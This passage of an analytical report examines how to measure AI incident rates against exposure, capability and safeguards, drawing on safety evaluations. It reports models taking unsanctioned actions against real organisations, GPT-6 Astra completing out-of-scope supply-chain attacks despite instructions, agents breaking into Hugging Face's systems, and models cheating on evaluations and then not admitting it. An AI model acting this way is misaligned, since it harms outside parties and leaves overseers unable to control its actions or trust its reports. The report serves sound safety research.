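|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

To allow for uncertainty, the analyst gives each estimate a factor u, such that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. A computer draws many random values from these ranges and classifies each draw. A draw is unclassifiable if either trend changes by less than about 5%. If a trend rises in some draws and falls in others, the method then moves more weight to "unclassifiable".

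Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to five harms.

| Harm | Change in harm | Change in exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of self-driving vehicles | 537 to 1,021 reports | 57 to 187 million miles | Mitigating (91%) |
| Chatbots' responses to users at risk of self-harm | 2.4 to 4 million poor responses | 4 to 12 million conversations | Mitigating (58.6%) |
| AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms | Unclear | Unknown | Unclassifiable |
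| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition | Unclear | Rising, amount uncertain | Unclassifiable |
| Deepfake investment scams | Probably rising | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |

The vehicle result is the best supported. Regulators require crash reports, so the probability of reporting should be high and fairly stable. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The weak point is the 2025 mileage, which Mengesha and colleagues scaled up from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator. They assumed Waymo drives about 59% of all self-driving miles, the average of its 49% share of miles and its 68% share of crash reports. Using 49% would give a rate of about 4.4, and 68% about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the rate falls with either share.

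The chatbot result is much less certain. The estimated rate of poor responses fell from 60% to about 33%, but with the uncertainty factors that Mengesha and colleagues chose, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 82% to a rise of 73%. The harm estimate also depends on the exposure estimate, because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of poor responses. Most errors in the number of conversations therefore cancel when they divide harm by that number to get the rate.

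The estimated improvement therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own figures on how well successive ChatGPT models handled such conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to all chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers, which they describe as designed to agree with users. The estimate also covers a type of chatbot response, and actual self-harm could follow a different trend.

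Still, the example shows that raw counts can mislead. For the same question, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two to 12, while the estimated number of poor responses rose 1.7-fold and their rate fell. An automated estimate of people harmed in those entries rose from two to at least 10,014, mostly because two of the 2025 entries covered large groups instead of individual cases.

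The rate of a "mitigating" harm could fall because existing safeguards are working, as Mengesha and colleagues suggest, or because most new use is low-risk. They acknowledge that the categories don't measure the scale of a harm, so a "mitigating" harm can still be large and growing. Comparing just two periods also hides any spike between them.

They also argue that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. For reporting, this holds only if the probability of reporting stays constant, and Atherton's remarks suggest that it has not for news-based databases. Two sources can also disagree about the same trend. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two wrongful arrests due to facial recognition in 2022 and two in 2024, while the automated count from the AI Incident Database rose from six to between 15 and 71.

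Deliberate harms are the hardest to classify, because exposure includes failed attacks that nobody reports. Recorded data breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while the sector's total rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the breached organisations were of unknown size, and the group of contributors changes every year, so the fall may be only noise.

Complaints to the FBI about investment scams rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or a consumer organisation. If that share had risen to 7.3%, complaints would have grown by about half with no increase in the number of victims.

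## Linking incident rates to capability and its drivers

A reliable incident rate would show whether AI use had become more dangerous, but not why. Training compute and better algorithms affect incidents indirectly, by making models more capable. Greater capability changes what models can do, how many people use them, what those people let them control and how carefully developers guard them. Some of these changes raise the incident rate and others lower it.

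### Four paths from compute to incidents

Greater capability can lower or raise incident rates. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, such as giving wrong medical advice, but it can also do damage that a weaker model could not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had OpenAI's models attack a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and the network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against real organisations.

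Better models can also cost less to use for a given task. In the same test, a typical success cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. Lower costs mainly increase exposure. They change the incident rate only if the added use is riskier or safer than existing use.

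People also give capable models more autonomy and access. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that people increasingly entrust AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. Longer tasks can also raise the risk per task, even when agents become more reliable at each step. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of a harmful error at each step. In a task of 100 steps, the chance of at least one is about 10%. If a better agent makes half as many harmful errors per step but works on tasks of 1,000 steps, the chance is 39%, about four times as high.

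Safeguards push incident rates down, and developers add them partly because their models have become more capable. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* compared how long AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly 40-fold. Meanwhile, models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025.

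The table gives invented effects of one new model generation on the incident rate.

| Path | Rate multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Capability, with everything else fixed | 0.9 |
| Wider use, including riskier uses | 1.2 |
| Greater autonomy and access | 1.8 |
| Safeguards | 0.5 |
| All four together | 0.97 |

An analyst who related the rate to capability alone would find almost no effect. Controlling for safeguards would change the estimate to 1.94, also controlling for access would lower it to 1.08, and adding the mix of uses would lower it to 0.9. All four estimates are correct, but a coefficient on capability has no clear meaning until the analyst says what the regression holds fixed. The coefficient also depends on developers' choices. If they added no safeguards to the next generation, the rate in this example would nearly double.

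### Safeguards as a confounder

Developers tend to put the strongest safeguards on the most dangerous models, so capability confounds comparisons of incident rates with and without safeguards. Suppose a weak model with no special safeguards causes 10 incidents per million uses. A stronger model would cause 40, but its safeguards prevent 60% of them, which leaves 16. A comparison of the two models would show 60% more incidents with safeguards, even though the safeguards prevented 24 incidents per million uses.

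Safeguards can also confound the effect of capability. Developers adopt some safeguards for reasons unrelated to a particular model's capability, such as a new law or an accident at another company. If these safeguards spread while models are improving, a regression that omits safeguards will attribute the resulting drop in incidents to capability. Safeguards that a developer adds because a model is more capable are mediators, so an analyst who wants to estimate capability's total effect should not control for them.

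A developer may well add the same safeguard for both reasons, and incident databases don't usually record how strong a model's safeguards were. The time needed to find a jailbreak is a possible measure of that strength, but it concerns deliberate misuse and would be of little use for accidents.

### Why a dozen yearly counts are not enough

Suppose an analyst had 12 years of incident counts and a good measure of exposure, and wanted to separate the effects of capability, the mix of uses, access and safeguards. All four have risen nearly every year. If any three of them predict 98% of the variation in the fourth, the variance of each estimated effect is 50 times what it would be if the four were uncorrelated (a variance inflation factor of 50).

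To see what this does, treat each year as 100 incidents, with a variance four times the mean because incidents cluster. The standard error of a coefficient, per standard deviation of its driver, is then

√(50 × 0.04 / 12) ≈ 0.41

A driver that rises steadily for 12 years moves by about 3.2 standard deviations. The 95% interval for its total contribution therefore extends a factor of about 13 above and below the estimate. An estimate of no effect would be compatible with a 13-fold increase in the incident rate or a 92% cut.

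Monthly counts would give 144 observations instead of 12, but they would cover the same 1,200 incidents and the same four rising trends. The useful cases would again be those that depart from these trends, such as a capable model released without the usual safeguards or an old model given new kinds of access.

### Incidents compared with use

No study seems to have related the rate of real-world incidents to capability, training compute or model generation yet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, by comparing incidents with use. Its incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's safety disclosures and Anthropic's safety disclosures. Its usage index combines ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages, tokens and business spending on access to models, with spending counted twice.

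From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose from 1 to 3.8 and the use index from 1 to 19.3, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The ratio still fell whichever single series Trout and colleagues left out, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. When they left out two series at a time, it fell in 35 of 36 versions. The exception relied only on the companies' disclosures, and its incident index rose 146-fold, which Trout and colleagues attribute to missing data for 2023. All these versions reuse the same few series, so they are far from independent tests.

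The size of the fall is much less certain. The only comparison within one company covers 2024 to 2025, when OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. Actions and reports per message therefore fell by about 12% in a year, whereas the combined indices imply an average fall of more than half each year. Moderation figures are also a poor measure of incidents, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge, because they include harm that the company prevented and rise when the company looks harder for violations.

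This study does not link the falling ratio to capability. With only three yearly data points, any driver that rose steadily from 2023 to 2025 would correlate almost perfectly with the fall. The ratio also does not measure severity. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, and contrast a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with wrongful-death cases in 2025.

Another study groups incidents by type of model but does not adjust for how much each type was used. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 high-severity incidents in AI services between April and June 2025, and about 75% involved non-reasoning models. The incident rate for reasoning models would be three times that for non-reasoning models if non-reasoning models handled 90% of requests, but only a third as high if they handled half. Most of the incidents were server errors,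 so even rates adjusted for use would mainly measure service reliability.

### Tests with fixed exposure

Evaluators can control exposure by giving models a known number of attempts at the same task. They can also read the record of every attempt, so the incident count depends much less on press coverage. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) provides such data, although the test was designed to measure cyber skills. In July 2026, seven models attempted a security challenge in 122 runs. AISI found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, but no resulting real-world harm.

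Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but the models had different numbers of runs. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

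If the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 11–35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5–15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models with the same underlying rate would differ this much only about 2% of the time. The other five models had no incidents, but this is weaker evidence because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model with incidents in a quarter of its runs would still have an 8% chance of having none in nine runs.

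Even with a known number of runs, the incident rates are hard to compare because conditions differed between runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the challenge. If Mythos 5 had a larger share of these runs than GPT-5.6 Sol, the faulty prompts explain part of the gap between the two models.

AISI later compared three OpenAI models in simulations with no connection to live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Growth in use or media attention cannot explain this 4.6-fold difference between Astra and Sol.

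### From a difference between models to its cause

To complete an attack, a model must attempt it and succeed. Astra's greater skill and a greater willingness to act probably both contributed to the difference between its results and Sol's. Skill alone could produce the observed figures if each model had attempted an attack in 35% of runs and Astra had succeeded in 83% of its attempts and Sol in 18%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as significantly better than Sol at finding and exploiting security flaws. The evidence for greater willingness is AISI's finding that Astra also carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models.

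Neither explanation identifies a driver. Astra and Sol differ in more than capability, since OpenAI says it also changed Astra's alignment training at stages from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. With only two models to compare, no regression can separate the effects of compute, data, algorithms and alignment training.

The test may have affected the models differently. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so this reply could influence only Astra. AISI also rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks. Testing one model under two sets of instructions isolates the effect of the instructions, but testing two different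 models does not isolate the effect of capability.

None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, and it considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because a model may behave differently if it detects signs of a simulation. OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned or potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and professional computer environments. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from OpenAI's system card. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra drew 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol drew 73.

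Both results could be right because the tasks were different, and which model is safer in practice would depend on how people use it. Suppose that a flag and a completed attack each count as one incident, and that real use is a mixture of OpenAI's coding tasks and AISI's simulations. Astra then has the lower overall rate if fewer than about 3 in 1,000 uses resemble AISI's simulations, and the higher rate if more do.

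A critical review, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests on everyday tasks. The objection is fair if the main concern is rare but serious behaviour, which such tests may never provoke. The coding result is still useful for estimating how often a coding assistant will misbehave in normal work.

The ranking of models also depends on what evaluators count. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs on its cyber evaluations, compared with 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Cheating here means any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve the goal. In the challenge with 122 runs, by contrast, Mythos 5 did worse than Sol.

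### Dependence between incidents

The intervals above assume independent runs, but a single mistake can lead to several incidents. Help Net Security reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations because a misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. Incidents at different developers can also share a cause. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unsanctioned actions in July in the same AISI evaluation, under the same policy on internet access, so these actions are not two independent pieces of evidence about the industry.

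Disclosures can cluster too. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testers disclosed new cases on the same day in August. AISI responded to its own incident by auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, which could reveal older cases all at once.

A standard formula shows how much information dependence removes. The average of n independent observations has a variance of σ²/n. If the observations come in groups of m, and any two in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. The effective sample size is therefore

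n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Twelve incidents in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, count as 12/3.4, or about 3.5 independent incidents. An estimate of the share of incidents due to misconfiguration, for example, would have a margin of error 1.8 times as wide as the usual formula gives.

Very large events add few independent observations because the agents involved are correlated. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, and METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part. Treated as one group with a correlation of 0.8 between agents, they count as 1.25 independent agents. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 10.

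The runs in AISI's July challenge were also connected, because some agents used accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI says that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came primarily from one agent's sustained activity. If the nine Mythos 5 runs count as only three independent runs, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to three against one, a difference that chance could easily produce. A database could record these events as 19 incidents, 10 or one. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" requires actual harm, so the count by that definition would probably be zero.

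The sample size also depends on the question. Forty-three runs provide a fair amount of evidence about how Mythos 5 behaves in this challenge. In a study of how misbehaviour changes with capability, however, each model is one observation, and AISI tested only seven. More runs would make the estimated rate for each model more precise but would not increase the number of models. Data on incidents in ordinary use have a similar limitation, since three providers account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, according to Trout and colleagues. A single flaw in one widely used model could therefore cause incidents at hundreds of companies.

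### Investigating a single incident

Investigators try to find out which conditions led to a particular event and what would have prevented it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes a framework by Ezell and colleagues for investigating incidents that involve AI agents. Investigators using it look for causes in how developers built the system, in the context (such as which tools the agent could use) and in the agent's own errors, such as misreading a request. The framework also specifies which activity logs they need to tell these causes apart.

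AISI names several contributing factors in the July incident. The task was hard, and the faulty prompts sometimes made it harder. The agents had open internet access, the instructions did not say how they could use it, and the evaluation had no live monitoring. OpenAI also cites the missing instructions. AISI checked the records and found that some agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had the information needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompts cannot be the whole cause.

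Investigating an incident can identify a cause that statistical attribution would miss, such as internet access in AISI's evaluation. AISI had deliberately enabled access in all 122 runs, so a regression across them could not estimate its effect. An investigator can still conclude that access was necessary, because without it the agents could not have reached anyone outside the test. It was not sufficient, because the great majority of runs had access and no incident. The investigation shows that blocking access would have prevented these actions, but not how much blocking it would lower another evaluator's incident rate.

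Statistical attribution is better than investigating individual incidents at finding causes that make incidents slightly more frequent. If a software update raised the rate from 10 to 12 per million uses, investigators could not tell whether a given incident was one of the extra two. Comparing rates over enough uses could detect the increase, but it would not explain any individual incident.

Capability is hard to assess from a single case for the same reason. The log of a Mythos 5 run may show what the agent did and what it wrote about its reasons, but not whether a model trained with half the compute would have done the same. Investigators also have to be cautious about a model's account of its actions, since Axios reports that models often failed to admit cheating when AISI questioned them afterwards. In October 2026, AISI published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 acted as it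 did.

Evaluators can combine the two approaches by turning an investigated incident into a simulation and running many models through it, with and without each suspected cause. Comparing runs of the same model would measure the effects of access, instructions and safeguards, and comparing models of different sizes from one family would show the effect of scale. After its September simulations, AISI called information from earlier incidents a valuable tool for assessing models and said its methods could be substantially scaled up. It added that evaluators must also spot kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, which remains an open technical problem.
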